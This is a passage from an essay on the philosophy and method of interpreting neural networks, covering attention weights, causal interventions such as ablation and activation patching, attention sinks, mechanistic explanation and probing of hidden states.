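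How much this matters depends on what comes after the changed quantity. In the recurrent classifier, only a weighted sum, a dot product and a sigmoid come after the attention weights, so the formula gives the correct output for any weights, though some choices of weights may be of little interest. In a transformer, dozens of layers may follow, and an unusual hidden state can disturb them just as a text with missing words can. A large change in the output is then weak evidence about the altered head.

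Woodward's theory can accommodate this, because a relation only has to hold over some range of changes to be useful in an explanation. A claim about attention should therefore include the range over which it holds. For example, an explanation might correctly predict what would happen if a head split its attention evenly between two relevant passages, but not what would happen if it attended only to a comma.

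Wiegreffe and Pinter's trained adversary, by contrast, really is another model, so its behavior is not the outcome of an intervention on the original.

### More precise interventions

Millière and Buckner defend interventions partly because they doubt that reading a network's internal values is enough. They imagine throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Someone with the right equipment might be able to work out the word from the ripples, but this wouldn't show that the pond represents the word. Likewise, a network's internal values can contain information that plays no part in its behavior. They also think pictures of attention patterns are far too little evidence for strong conclusions about how information flows through a network.

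The simplest intervention is ablation, which disables a neuron or a larger component. Millière and Buckner consider its results hard to interpret, because networks tend to spread information about one feature over many neurons and use one neuron for several features. Disabling a neuron can therefore slightly damage several features without removing any of them.

They prefer interventions that edit one piece of information in a direction that a hypothesis specifies. They describe a 2021 experiment in which Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues studied how BERT makes a verb agree with its subject across a relative clause, as in "The actors that the director likes are tired". The researchers trained simple classifiers to tell from a hidden state whether a word was inside a relative clause, and used them to find the directions in which the hidden state varied with this fact. The researchers then moved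 the verb's hidden state along those directions and left the rest of it unchanged.

If BERT uses clause boundaries to find the subject, wrongly marking the verb as inside the clause should cause more agreement errors, and marking it as outside should cause fewer. Millière and Buckner think a causal effect is confirmed when both predictions hold. The second is less likely to hold by accident, because random damage seldom makes a model more accurate.

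Activation patching uses values that the network itself has computed. In Millière and Buckner's example, a researcher does the following:

1. Run the model on "The capital of France is" and save its internal values.
2. Run it on "The capital of Germany is", to which it answers "Berlin".
3. Repeat the second run, but replace one component's value with the saved one.

If the answer moves toward "Paris", the component contains information that affects the answer. Patching measures a total effect, since everything downstream of the component can change in response. The new value is realistic, but its combination with the other activations may not be, because the rest of the network is still processing a question about Germany.

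Millière and Buckner acknowledge that these methods usually need full access to a model's parameters, which the developers of many leading models do not provide. Many also take a lot of computation, and spurious features can mislead researchers.

### Removing attention weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested how well the size of attention weights predicts their effects. They trained classifiers with five or ten possible answers to identify the topics of questions on Yahoo Answers and the ratings in reviews on IMDb, Amazon and Yelp. In the main design, one layer of attention combined the words in each sentence and another combined the sentences. Serrano and Smith set some of the weights in the final attention layer to zero, scaled up the others to add up to 1 and ran the last step again.

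They first removed the sentence with the highest weight and, separately, a random sentence. Removing the highest-weight sentence nearly always changed the output probabilities more, and in most of the exceptions the two weights were close. But the changes were often tiny. Depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the model's decision in 84% to 90% of texts. In about 8% to 12%, only removing the highest-weight sentence changed it.

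A little algebra helps to explain this. Let S be the weighted sum of the output scores, as in the recurrent classifier, and suppose that one position has weight α and score u. After someone removes it and scales up the other weights, the sum is (S − αu) / (1 − α), so the change is:

α(S − u) / (1 − α)

A high weight therefore has a large effect only if the score at that position is far from the weighted average of all the scores. If five sentences all suggest that a question is about sports, removing the one with the most attention leaves four that suggest the same. Serrano and Smith think such repetition probably explains some of the unchanged decisions. They were still surprised by how many decisions stayed the same, because most of these texts had ten sentences or fewer.

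They next removed items one by one from the top of a ranking until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. Ranking by attention needed fewer than a random order, but often more than ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight, which measures how much a tiny increase in that weight would strengthen the decision. In every model whose encoder mixed information across positions, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more.

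This is unsurprising from Woodward's point of view, because the gradient measures how the output would change if the weight changed, which the weight's current value alone does not show. In the recurrent classifier, the derivative of the weighted sum with respect to αₜ is uₜ, the output score that a heatmap leaves out.

The encoder also affected the results. In models with a recurrent encoder and one layer of attention over all the words, Serrano and Smith often had to remove a large share of the words before the decision changed. They had to remove fewer when each hidden state drew on only a few neighboring words, and fewer still when each drew on a single word. In the single-word models, attention ranked the words about as well as the gradient did, or better. This fits Jain and Wallace's suspicion that recurrent encoders spread the information from a few words over many positions.

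Serrano and Smith conclude that attention is a noisy guide to importance. Attention weights still affect the output, as the comparison with random sentences shows.

### Raising attention to function words

In July 2026, Dangal and Shakya tried a similar intervention on language models in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*. They suspected that articles, prepositions and punctuation help a model carry context across a clause. If these tokens help because the model attends to them, more attention should help more. Dangal and Shakya added a constant to the attention scores at these positions, before the softmax, in every head of every layer. The largest constant raised the average attention on these tokens at a distance of five tokens by 16% to 24%.

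The models gained little or nothing. GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B showed no reliable improvement. OPT-1.3B did slightly better at distances of 10 to 30 tokens and slightly worse at 40 to 90, so the net effect was close to zero. LLaMA-3.2-3B did worse, but that result comes from only two runs.

Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly describes a model's behavior and has little influence on it. They think function words matter because of the information in their hidden states. They report as evidence that inserting commas at clause boundaries harmed predictions less than inserting random content words. In GPT-2, at a distance of 80 tokens, the commas lowered the probability of the right word by 0.007 and the random words by 0.029. But the random words were also placed at random, which may account for part of the difference.

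The attention experiment is too weak for such a broad conclusion. Dangal and Shakya checked the rise in attention at only one distance, five tokens, although their argument depends most on the disappointing results at 40 to 90 tokens. They changed every head in the same way, so benefits from some heads could have canceled harm from others. It is also unclear what outcome they measured. They report effects in percentage points of "degradation", and their formula for degradation compares attention at different distances. If they used that formula here, they measured attention twice and did not measure the models' predictions.

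They also argue that a faster decline in attention with distance does not predict worse retrieval of names from earlier in a text, but in their best comparison, the model whose attention declined faster did worse. At 80 tokens, attention had fallen by 82% in OPT-1.3B and by 90% in LLaMA-3.2-1B. OPT-1.3B ranked the right name above three distractors in 84% of trials, and LLaMA-3.2-1B did so in 58.5%. A comparison of two models is not enough to show that attention caused the difference.

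### Transplanting attention in visual reasoning

Changing attention had a clearer effect in models that answer questions about images. Some of these models produce a series of vectors between two special markers before they answer, instead of reasoning in words. In *Beyond Visual Memory*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (June 2026) found little sign that these vectors store visual details, though developers often assume they do. When they replaced the vectors with zeros, random values or fixed values, average accuracy changed by at most 2.7 percentage points. Since such values are unusual, they also inserted vectors from real runs on other questions. The models then gave the other question's answer only 5% to 13% of the time, less than the 25% expected by chance.

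Several of the models attended to a smaller part of the image while producing the vectors than while answering. To test whether this narrower focus helped, Guo and colleagues picked questions that a model answered correctly with the vectors and incorrectly without them. They ran the model without the vectors and changed how it distributed its attention over the image as it answered. They kept the total attention on the image constant, because a model might also do better if it simply attended more to the image and less to the text.

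Guo and colleagues tried three patterns: the model's own pattern from when it was producing the vectors, an equally concentrated pattern in random places, and a pattern on the object in question. The table shows the share of questions the model answered correctly with each pattern. MVH is their own method, and ILVR is an earlier one.

| Model | Transplanted pattern | Random places | Correct object | Questions |
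|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVH, supervised training | 47% | 42% | 60% | 45 |
| MVH, reinforcement learning | 39% | 33% | 56% | 18 |
| ILVR, first stage | 36% | 33% | 49% | 78 |

Guo and colleagues chose questions that the model got wrong, so every figure would be zero without any change to attention. Changing attention clearly changed some answers. But the transplanted pattern scored only 3 to 6 percentage points higher than the random places, which could easily be due to chance. So the results give little support to the claim that a model succeeded because it attended to these parts of the image *rather than others*.

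It is more plausible that the model succeeded because its attention was concentrated rather than spread out, but the experiment doesn't establish this either. If a disturbance made the model drop its wrong answer and choose randomly among the three remaining options, it would be right a third of the time, which is close to two of the three figures for attention on random places. Testing an equally large change that spreads attention more widely would help separate the two explanations. Attention on the correct object recovered the most answers, which suggests that location matters, at least when attention is on the right object.

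### When the rest of the network responds

An intervention may have little effect even when the quantity matters. In Serrano and Smith's classifiers, other sentences could supply the same information. In a transformer, later components can also compensate by changing what they do.

When researchers disable an attention head, later components partly compensate for the loss, and how much they compensate varies from input to input. This effect is known as self-repair, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study of it by Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda. It happens without new training. Later heads read from the residual stream, so what they add to it depends on what is already there.

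Suppose one head adds 2 to the score of the correct token. A later head usually adds nothing, but it adds 1.5 if the first head's contribution is missing. Disabling the first head lowers the score by only 0.5, which is its total effect. If we disable it and hold the later head at its original value, the score falls by 2, which is its direct effect. Keeping everything else fixed, as Grimsley and colleagues wanted for all causal explanations, is the right rule for measuring the direct effect.

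Both numbers are correct, but they are useful for different purposes. A developer who wants to delete the head to save computation needs to know that the score will fall by 0.5, while someone studying how the intact model arrived at its score needs to know that the head contributed 2. Millière and Buckner note that researchers can switch off many heads in trained language models without much loss of performance, so these heads appear redundant or superfluous. Some of them may still contribute a good deal to the intact model's output.

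Hu and colleagues compare self-repair in transformers with experiments on zebra finches. Temporarily silencing a brain region disrupts the bird's singing at once, but if researchers destroy the region permanently, the singing suffers for a while and then recovers. They attribute this difference to sudden silencing disturbing the circuits downstream, so its effect does not isolate what the region itself does. Unlike the birds, which recover over time, a transformer compensates within a single run.

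The comparison with suddenly silencing a brain region is useful, but it mainly illustrates the opposite mistake. Sudden silencing can make the region look more necessary for singing than it is, whereas self-repair can make an important attention head look unimportant.

When Guo and colleagues set the two special markers to zero in the MVH model with supervised training, average accuracy fell by 59 percentage points, far more than when they replaced the vectors between the markers. But the model also got stuck, producing block after block of vectors without finishing its answer. The markers seem to control when the model starts and stops producing vectors. Someone who saw only the fall in accuracy might have concluded that the markers contained the visual details needed to answer the questions.

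## From a cause to a part of a mechanism

The two markers in the MVH model had a large effect on accuracy, although they probably contained none of the visual details the questions were about. A computer's power supply is a more extreme example. Cutting the power changes the output, so the power is a cause, but it doesn't explain how a language model gets from "The capital of France is" to "Paris".

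The contrast class excludes the power supply, because the power is on whether the model answers "Paris" or "Berlin". Other irrelevant relations are harder to exclude. *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations* (Siegel and Craver, 2023) gives three examples from research on memory. When people complete a memory from a partial prompt, a brain region may become active only because it receives signals from the region that completes the memory. Removing a region may abolish the ability because a neighboring region swells. Stimulating a region may bring back memories because the stimulation spreads to other regions. Woodward's conditions arguably exclude the swelling and the spreading, since both affect memory by a route that bypasses the region in question. But the region that only receives signals does respond when people complete a memory, and this doesn't help explain how they do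 it.

### Parts, activities and organization

Siegel and Craver trace the difficulty to two kinds of explanation. An etiological explanation cites what led up to an event. A constitutive explanation shows how the parts of a system work together so that the whole behaves as it does. If Anna heats a balloon with a hair dryer until it pops, the gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature, helps explain why it popped. But the law can't explain why gases expand when heated, because it only restates that fact more precisely, so a constitutive explanation has to describe what the molecules do.

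People ask both kinds of question about neural networks. "The score was negative because the review contained the word 'dreadful'" is an etiological explanation, and deleting the word is a reasonable way to test it. An attention weight belongs in a constitutive explanation because it describes something that happens inside the network while it computes the score.

Philosophers known as the new mechanists have concentrated on constitutive explanation. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2024) summarizes their account, which draws on Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) and Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2005). On this account, a mechanism consists of parts, their activities, and an organization that makes those activities together make up the phenomenon. In a bicycle, for example, the pedals turn, the chain pulls and the wheels roll, but they carry a rider only when they are connected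 in the right way.

To find a mechanism, scientists break the phenomenon down into simpler operations (decomposition) and work out which part performs each one (localization). Sometimes they also build a model from what they have found and check whether it behaves like the original (recomposition). A part can itself be a mechanism with smaller parts. Scientists stop dividing parts at whatever level their field treats as unproblematic.

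### Telling the working parts from the rest

Not every part of a system belongs to the mechanism for a given behavior. A bicycle's bell, for example, is part of the bicycle but does nothing to move it. *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (Craver, Glennan and Povich, 2021) calls something constitutively relevant to a phenomenon when it is part of the mechanism responsible for that phenomenon.

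Craver had proposed a test for this in 2007, called mutual manipulability. *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* states that the candidate must be a part of the whole, and that ideal interventions on either one must change the other. Suppose a language model repeats a name from earlier in a text, and someone suspects that a certain attention head does the copying. Disabling the head should make the copying worse, and giving the model a text with a name to copy should change what the head does. The power supply fails the test because it does the same thing whether or not there is a name to copy.

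Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter objected that the test misuses Woodward's theory. Woodward's conditions allow an intervention on one variable to affect a second variable only by way of the first. But copying consists partly of what the heads do, so a change to the copying includes a change in some of its parts rather than causing one. If we apply the conditions strictly, no part passes the test. If we relax them, the test treats the relation between part and whole as cause and effect, which most mechanists reject. Siegel and Craver cite David Lewis's remark that speaking a sentence does not cause the speaking of its first half. Krickel, in *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance*, summarizes the charge as inconsistency, since Craver used a theory of causation to define a relation that is supposed to be noncausal.

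The critics' own proposal starts from the fact that every attempt to change a whole without changing its working parts fails. As Şerban and Holm describe the proposal in *Constitutive Relevance in Interlevel Experiments*, we should infer that the parts make up the whole because this best explains the failures.

Craver and colleagues replied by separating the evidence for constitutive relevance from what constitutive relevance is. They kept a revised form of the test, which they call matched interlevel experiments, but only as a source of evidence. They argue that the relation itself is causal betweenness, meaning that a part is relevant if its activity lies on a causal path from the start of the phenomenon to its end. In the copying example, the text affects the head, and the head affects the next token. Both are ordinary causal relations, and neither requires a whole to act on its own parts.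 In *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, Baumgartner and Casini deny that the new account preserves the spirit of the old one while removing its confusion.

However that dispute is resolved, betweenness suits neural networks well, because every internal value has a definite place between the input and the output. But it excludes too little, since nearly every head in a transformer lies between the text and the next token and has at least a tiny effect. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point, that finding influential components is not enough to understand a mechanism. The paper looks for components that are few in number, account for a wide range of inputs, affect little besides the behavior being explained and remain faithful to the original model. Without the first criterion, a researcher could always correctly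 name the entire network as the cause.

### The mapping requirement

In 2011, David Kaplan and Craver proposed a minimum standard for constitutive explanations, the model-to-mechanism mapping requirement. As Siegel and Craver put it, a model has to reveal some details of the underlying mechanism, such as its parts, their activities or their organization. A model that only describes how outputs depend on inputs is a phenomenal model. It accurately describes the behavior that needs explaining, but it no more explains that behavior than saying a sleeping pill has a "dormitive virtue" explains why it makes people sleepy.

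A model can meet this requirement without complete detail. Siegel and Craver say explicitly that a model needn't include every detail and that adding more doesn't always improve it. A model that captures how the parts depend on one another but leaves out what they are made of still gives part of a constitutive explanation.

The simple models that LIME fits to a classifier's outputs are phenomenal models by this standard. They may show which words affected a score, but nothing in them corresponds to anything inside the classifier. An attention heatmap does better, since each shade corresponds to a number that the network multiplies by. That meets the requirement, which only separates constitutive explanations from redescriptions and doesn't guarantee that people will interpret the number correctly. Labels can also be empty, as when someone says that a model copies names because it has a "name-copying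 head" without showing how the head does it.

### Whether a neural network has a mechanism at all

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, recommend studying large networks as biologists study organisms, because training rather than a programmer produces their internal organization. One of their examples is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This finding explains the mistake and predicts others like it, whereas highlighting the label as the important region would not explain why CLIP relied on it.

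Kästner and Crook argue that a network's parts need not be neurons or layers. They are responding to the common worry that networks spread their work over so many neurons that they have no separate parts. They add that networks can be broken down to different degrees, and that only experiments can show how far.

In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez denies that networks contain genuine mechanisms. The new mechanists define parts and activities by their physical properties, but a network passes numbers from one calculation to the next. Páez therefore regards talk of causes inside a network as an analogy. The computer that runs the network does contain physical causes, but each run may use different physical elements, and Páez sees no way to match those elements with the network's mathematical operations.

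Rabiza gives two replies to a similar objection. The first is that an account of a network can be a "mechanism sketch", which deliberately leaves out the physical details. The second is that a computing system can count as a functional mechanism even when mathematics alone defines it. For example, a Turing machine, an idealized computer, has a tape and a device that reads and writes symbols on it, and the organized activities of these parts explain what the machine computes.

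An abstract function doesn't cause anything, as Páez says, but a network running on a computer is a physical process, and engineers built the computer so that its physical states correspond reliably to numbers. When researchers overwrite a value in memory, they change a physical state, and later states change as a result. This holds even if the next run uses different circuits, because different circuits can represent the same numbers. Páez also claims that nobody can verify the values inside a network's hidden layers, but that is true only of people who lack the parameters. He acknowledges that a theory like Woodward's, which requires no physical mechanism, would suit networks better than the theories he rejects. The remaining disagreement is mostly about the word "mechanism", and it doesn't affect how researchers should test a claim about an attention head.

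### A weight moves a value

In a transformer, an attention head's output at position t is the weighted sum of value vectors Σⱼ αₜⱼvⱼ, so position j contributes αₜⱼvⱼ. Even with a weight of 0.9, a position contributes almost nothing if its value vector has almost zero length. Goro Kobayashi and colleagues made this point in the title of their 2020 paper, *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, which analyzes transformers using vector lengths.

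The recurrent classifier works the same way, with output scores in place of value vectors. Multiplying each weight by its score distinguishes Model A from Model B, which a heatmap of the weights cannot do.

| | film | was | dreadful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight, both models | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Contribution in Model A | 0 | 0 | −3.15 |
| Contribution in Model B | −0.3 | −0.6 | −2.24 |

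These products correctly describe one step of the mechanism, but not the whole mechanism. They don't show whether the −3 at "film" in Model B came from "dreadful" or was there regardless of the text. In a transformer, the length of a contribution can also be misleading, because two long vectors may cancel out, or later layers may not use a vector's direction.

### Attention sinks

Transformers often give a large share of their attention to one position, called an attention sink, that seems irrelevant to the task. In language models, the sink is often the first token or a special token such as a separator. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested what sinks do.

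Their explanation for one kind of sink is that softmax forces a head's attention weights to sum to 1, so a head with nothing useful to add still has to attend to something. It can leave the hidden state almost unchanged by attending to a position whose value vector is close to zero.

A short calculation shows that the value has to be small. Suppose that the sink gets at least 1 − ε of the weight, no value vector is longer than V, and the head's output is no longer than δ. The other positions can contribute at most εV. The sink's own contribution therefore can't be longer than δ + εV, and its value vector can't be longer than:

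(δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

If V is 8, δ is 0.1 and the sink gets 99% of the weight, the sink's value vector has a length of at most about 0.18.

Fesser and colleagues trained a very small transformer, with a single attention head, on sequences of 32 random vectors. The model had to leave some vectors unchanged and turn the others into zero. Because the head's output is added to the existing vector, the head had to output zero to leave a vector unchanged. They provided a special first position that the head could use as a sink.

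After training, the positions that had to stay unchanged gave 99.29% of their attention to the first position, the sink, while those that had to become zero gave it 1.22%. After the head converted the value vectors for output, the sink's had an average length of 0.063, compared with 7.872 for ordinary positions. On these averages, the sink's 99.29% share contributes a vector of length 0.063, and the remaining 0.71% could contribute up to about 0.056 if all the other vectors pointed the same way. A heatmap would show one position with nearly all the attention, although the others may have contributed almost as much to the output.

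The researchers then changed either the value at the sink or the attention to it.

| Intervention | Task error | Change in output where the head should add nothing | Change in output elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.019 | 0 | 0 |
| Set the sink's value to zero | 0.019 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| Give the sink an ordinary value | 0.500 | 0.979 | 0.081 |
| Remove attention to the sink and rescale the rest | 0.144 | 0.500 | 0.081 |

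The value at the sink makes no practical difference as long as it stays close to zero, but attention to the sink makes a large difference because it keeps the head from picking up information from anywhere else. Someone who ran only the last test might wrongly conclude that the first position contains important information. The attention weight is a working part of the mechanism, but it doesn't measure the importance of the token it falls on.

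This small model was given a ready-made sink, so it can't show whether larger models learn the same mechanism. Fesser and colleagues therefore examined vision transformers that others had trained on real images. In DINOv2-G, some sinks had value vectors less than a fifth as long as the baseline. Setting these vectors to zero changed the model's final representation of the image very little, but replacing them with ordinary value vectors or removing attention to the sinks changed it much more.

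Other sinks, mostly in deeper layers, had value vectors of ordinary length and added nearly the same vector to many positions. Fesser and colleagues call this broadcasting. Removing these sinks' contributions changed the model's representations substantially, but replacing a sink's value with one from a different image had much less effect. These sinks therefore seem to broadcast something that hardly depends on the image.

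The two kinds of sink look alike in an attention map. The experiments show that the same pattern of attention weights can belong to different mechanisms, so a researcher has to look at the values to know which one it is. They don't establish how common each kind is in language models.

### Whether the head is a better part than the weight

An attention head is a more natural candidate for a part of a mechanism than an attention weight, which can't do anything by itself. The head computes the weights and uses them to move values. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, point out that each head in a layer computes its attention independently of the others, so researchers can disable one while the rest keep working. They describe heads that specialize in linking pronouns to the people they refer to.

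Two heads in different layers can copy a name from earlier in a text. Suppose the text is "Ms Okafor arrived. Everyone greeted Ms", and each word is one token.

1. In an early layer, a head at the position of "Okafor" attends to the token just before it. It adds to the hidden state at "Okafor" the information that the previous token was "Ms".
2. In a later layer, a second head at the final "Ms" produces a query that matches the key of any position whose previous token was "Ms". "Okafor" matches, so it gets most of the weight.
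3. The value vector at that position carries the identity of the token there. The second head moves it to the final position, where it raises the score of "Okafor" as the next token.

Researchers call the second head an induction head. A heatmap of its weights would show strong attention to "Okafor", which fits the output but doesn't show how the head found the name. The three steps also predict what interventions would do. If someone made the early head mark "arrived" instead of "Okafor" as the word that followed "Ms", the second head should attend to "arrived" and the model should favor it as the next word. Disabling the early head should ruin the copying, even though that head doesn't copy the name itself.

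Some current methods don't explain attention patterns. Anthropic's attribution graphs, introduced in 2025, trace how features (meaningful directions in a hidden state) affect one another and the output on a particular prompt. They hold the attention patterns fixed at their values from the original run, so a graph can show that "Okafor" reached the final position through an attention head, but not why the head attended to it. Later in 2025, Anthropic researchers extended the method to explain the patterns. Because an attention score is a dot product, they can split it into contributions from pairs of features, one at each position. In the example, the important pair would be "this token is 'Ms'" at the end of the text and "the previous token was 'Ms'" at "Okafor".

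Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, note that heads and neurons are not always good parts of a mechanism because they often don't correspond neatly to one function. This has led researchers to look for larger or more distributed units. In the small model with a sink, for example, one head did two jobs, adding nothing at some positions and a great deal at others. Williams and colleagues also doubt that a network has one correct set of parts. Similarly, a biologist can study a cell or the channels in its membrane, and either study can describe a real mechanism.

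### A circuit that researchers rebuilt by hand

A circuit in InceptionV1, an image classifier without attention, shows how much evidence can support a claim about a mechanism. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, spans five early layers, and includes neurons that detect curves. Kästner and Crook describe how Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues explained these neurons.

The researchers generated images that activated each neuron strongly and grouped the neurons by what they seemed to detect. They then followed the connections from the curve detectors back to the input. Neurons that detect simple edges feed into neurons that detect short lines, and these feed into neurons that detect longer lines and rough curves. The curve detectors combine the outputs of those neurons.

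The researchers also showed the network artificial curves with different colors and fills, to rule out that the neurons recognized particular curved objects common in the training images. The neurons still responded. Finally, the researchers set the connections of a blank network by hand, following their account of the circuit, and its curve detectors responded much like the originals.

Kästner and Crook regard rebuilding the circuit as a severe test, one that a false account would probably have failed. But responses similar to the original network's would alone be weaker evidence than this suggests, since even the tiny XOR networks allowed thousands of explanations that fit perfectly. The case is strong because the researchers took the steps of their account from the trained network's connections and then showed that those steps were enough to produce similar responses.

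### Relevance, role and organization

Hu and colleagues separate three claims that researchers often conflate. A component is causally relevant if changing it changes the behavior. Its causal role is the operation it performs. The organization is how the components' roles depend on one another. Ablation usually supports only a claim of causal relevance, because several accounts of what a component does can predict the same damage. To identify a role, researchers have to propose an operation and predict which later quantities should change, how they should change, and which should stay the same.

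Another experiment by Fesser and colleagues shows the difference between causal relevance and role. They trained a two-layer transformer to pick one vector from a sequence and add a transformed copy of it to every position. The first layer learned to put 93% of its attention on the chosen vector, and the second layer 97%. Setting the chosen vector's value to zero in the first layer raised the error from 0.05 to 4.37, and doing so in the second raised it to 3.07. Both values were therefore causally relevant, and the first might seem more important.

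The researchers then replaced the value with one from the chosen vector in a different sequence. If a layer delivers the content, the output should then contain the other sequence's content. In the second layer it did. The error relative to the output expected from the other sequence's content fell from 1.91 to 0.23. The effect of the replacement differed sharply between the layers, which zeroing the values had not revealed.

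Showing how the parts of a mechanism are organized requires another kind of test. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that had to wait before making a movement. During the wait, neural activity in a motor area on both sides of the brain predicted the movement. The two sides might have maintained this activity independently or depended on each other. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the wait was over. This suggests that either side can maintain the activity and help restore it in the other, which silencing only one side could not have established.

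The same approach would help with attention heads that seem to do the same job. Disabling two copying heads separately and then together can show whether one makes up for the loss of the other. Changing what the rest of a network can do also reveals dependencies. Fesser and colleagues trained a vision transformer with gates that let heads reduce their own output, so that a head could add nothing without a sink. Sinks with tiny values fell from an average of 0.25 per image to zero, as the softmax explanation predicts. But broadcasting sinks rose from 0.09 per image to 3.80, so the gates had also changed how the network shared information.

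Hu and colleagues add that the choice of part is a hypothesis. Researchers who start with heads tend to find explanations in terms of heads, and should check whether a smaller or larger unit accounts for the behavior better. In some of the work Hu and colleagues cite, a circuit's steps stayed much the same during training and across model sizes, while the heads that carried them out changed. An explanation that names the steps could therefore apply to more versions of a model than one that names only a single head.

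## Whether the internal state is described correctly

An explanation also includes a description of what its quantity represents, and that description can be wrong even when the quantity affects the output. "The classifier put 70% of its attention on the position of 'dreadful'" is a measurement. "The classifier attended to the word 'dreadful'" also assumes that the hidden state at that position represents that word, which may be false in a BiLSTM. "This feature stands for Texas" requires even more interpretation, because a network's computations don't include labels for what its features represent.

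Such a label can imply that a state carries information about something, that later steps use the information, and that the state can be wrong about it. Evidence for one of these claims is often not evidence for the others.

### Information, use and misrepresentation

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, requires all three before a part of a language model counts as representing a property:

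1. Information: the part's hidden states carry information about the property.
2. Use: the model uses this information to perform its task.
3. Misrepresentation: a hidden state could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property for some input.

The third criterion requires that a state can be wrong. Although error is usually a defect, the possibility of error distinguishes a label such as "dog", which can be applied to the wrong animal, from mere information. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that on the philosopher Fred Dretske's definition, a state can carry the information that something is so only if it really is so. Smoke, for example, carries the information that there is a fire only if there is one.

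It is hard to say what a state stands for unless the state can be wrong. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) starts from the naive view that a brain state represents dogs because dogs cause it. If a fox at dusk also causes it, we would like to say that the state stands for dogs and was wrong about the fox. But on the naive view, it might just as well stand for "dog or fox at dusk" and have been right both times. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. One influential answer is that a state stands for whatever evolution, or a history of successful use, shaped it to detect. Language models did not evolve, but training might give their states functions in a similar way.

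Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, found that philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the word "representation" in three main ways. At the first level, any state that statistically depends on something represents it, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. At the second, the information must also be useful for the system's goals or in a format that later steps could use. The signals leaving the retina, for example, contain the identity of the object in view, but not in an easily usable format, because extracting it takes a lot of further processing. At the third level, the state must actually affect what happens later.

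A state can misrepresent only at the second and third levels. For example, people often see faces in electrical outlets. At the first level, where only information matters, the brain area that responds represents "face or face-like object", so the response is correct. At the second level, the same response is an error if the area's function is to detect other people. At the third level, a state misrepresents when it makes the system act as if something false were true, as when a robot's hand closes on empty air.

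Showing that an internal state causes a behavior may not settle what the state represents. Baker and colleagues mention a region of the frog's brain that responds to small dark moving spots and triggers the frog's strike at prey. Researchers have known this for decades but still debate what the region represents.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which makes claims about representation less general. It also argues that misrepresentation explains nothing by itself, so Harding shouldn't include it among the criteria for identifying representations. This second objection may be right if we only want to know whether a state represents *something*. But to decide between the labels "dog" and "dog or fox at dusk", we have to know which cases count as errors.

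### Reading a hidden state with a probe

Researchers usually test the first claim with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property from a network's hidden states. Ravfogel and colleagues used probes to find relative clauses in BERT.

A probe's success puts a lower limit on how much information the hidden states carry. Let Z be the property and h the hidden state. The information that h carries about Z is

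I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z beforehand and H(Z | h) is what remains for someone who knows h. The probe's expected loss (its cross-entropy, a standard penalty for confident mistakes) can't be lower than H(Z | h). So if half of all reviews are negative, which makes H(Z) one bit, and a probe for sentiment has a loss of 0.2 bits, the hidden states carry at least 0.8 bits about sentiment. A probe that fails proves much less, because another kind of probe might succeed.

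None of this shows that the network uses the information. Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers, one for the sentiment of a review and one for its length, and the final layer multiplies the length by zero. A probe could read the length perfectly even though it has no effect on the output. The same can happen in brains. Hu and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which researchers could decode an object's category from many parts of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorized the object.

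*Probing Classifiers* (2021), a survey of the method, notes that the implications of a successful probe are less obvious than researchers often assume. A probe may succeed partly because it has learned the task itself. John Hewitt and Percy Liang showed in 2019 that probes can beat chance on linguistically meaningless labels.

Harding still gives probes a role in testing whether a model uses information about a property. Nobody knows how the model's later layers decode the property, so Harding uses probes to represent the ways they might do it. If the later layers are linear, for example, only linear probes are suitable. The test is an intervention that makes every suitable probe less certain about the property and leaves probes for all other properties unaffected. If the model does worse afterwards, it was using the information. To test for misrepresentation, we would intervene to move the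 probes' predictions closer to the truth and see whether the model does better.

The requirement to leave other properties alone is hard to meet. Harding's example is BERT filling the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us" with "waves" rather than "wave". Suppose we remove information about which nouns are plural, and BERT can no longer choose between the two. It seems to have relied on that information, but we may also have damaged information about the sentence's grammatical structure, which the same hidden state carries. Harding admits that the full condition is demanding and expects researchers to relax it in practice.

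### Removing what a probe can read

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether the properties that probes can read from BERT matter to its predictions. They worked on the last hidden state before BERT predicts a word:

1. Train a linear probe to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech.
2. Remove from the hidden states the directions that the probe used.
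3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until no probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Give the altered hidden states to BERT's final layer and measure how often it still predicts the right word.

Damaging a hidden state in any way may lower accuracy, so they also removed the same number of random directions. For the results in the table, BERT's input included the word it was predicting, so its accuracy started at about 94%.

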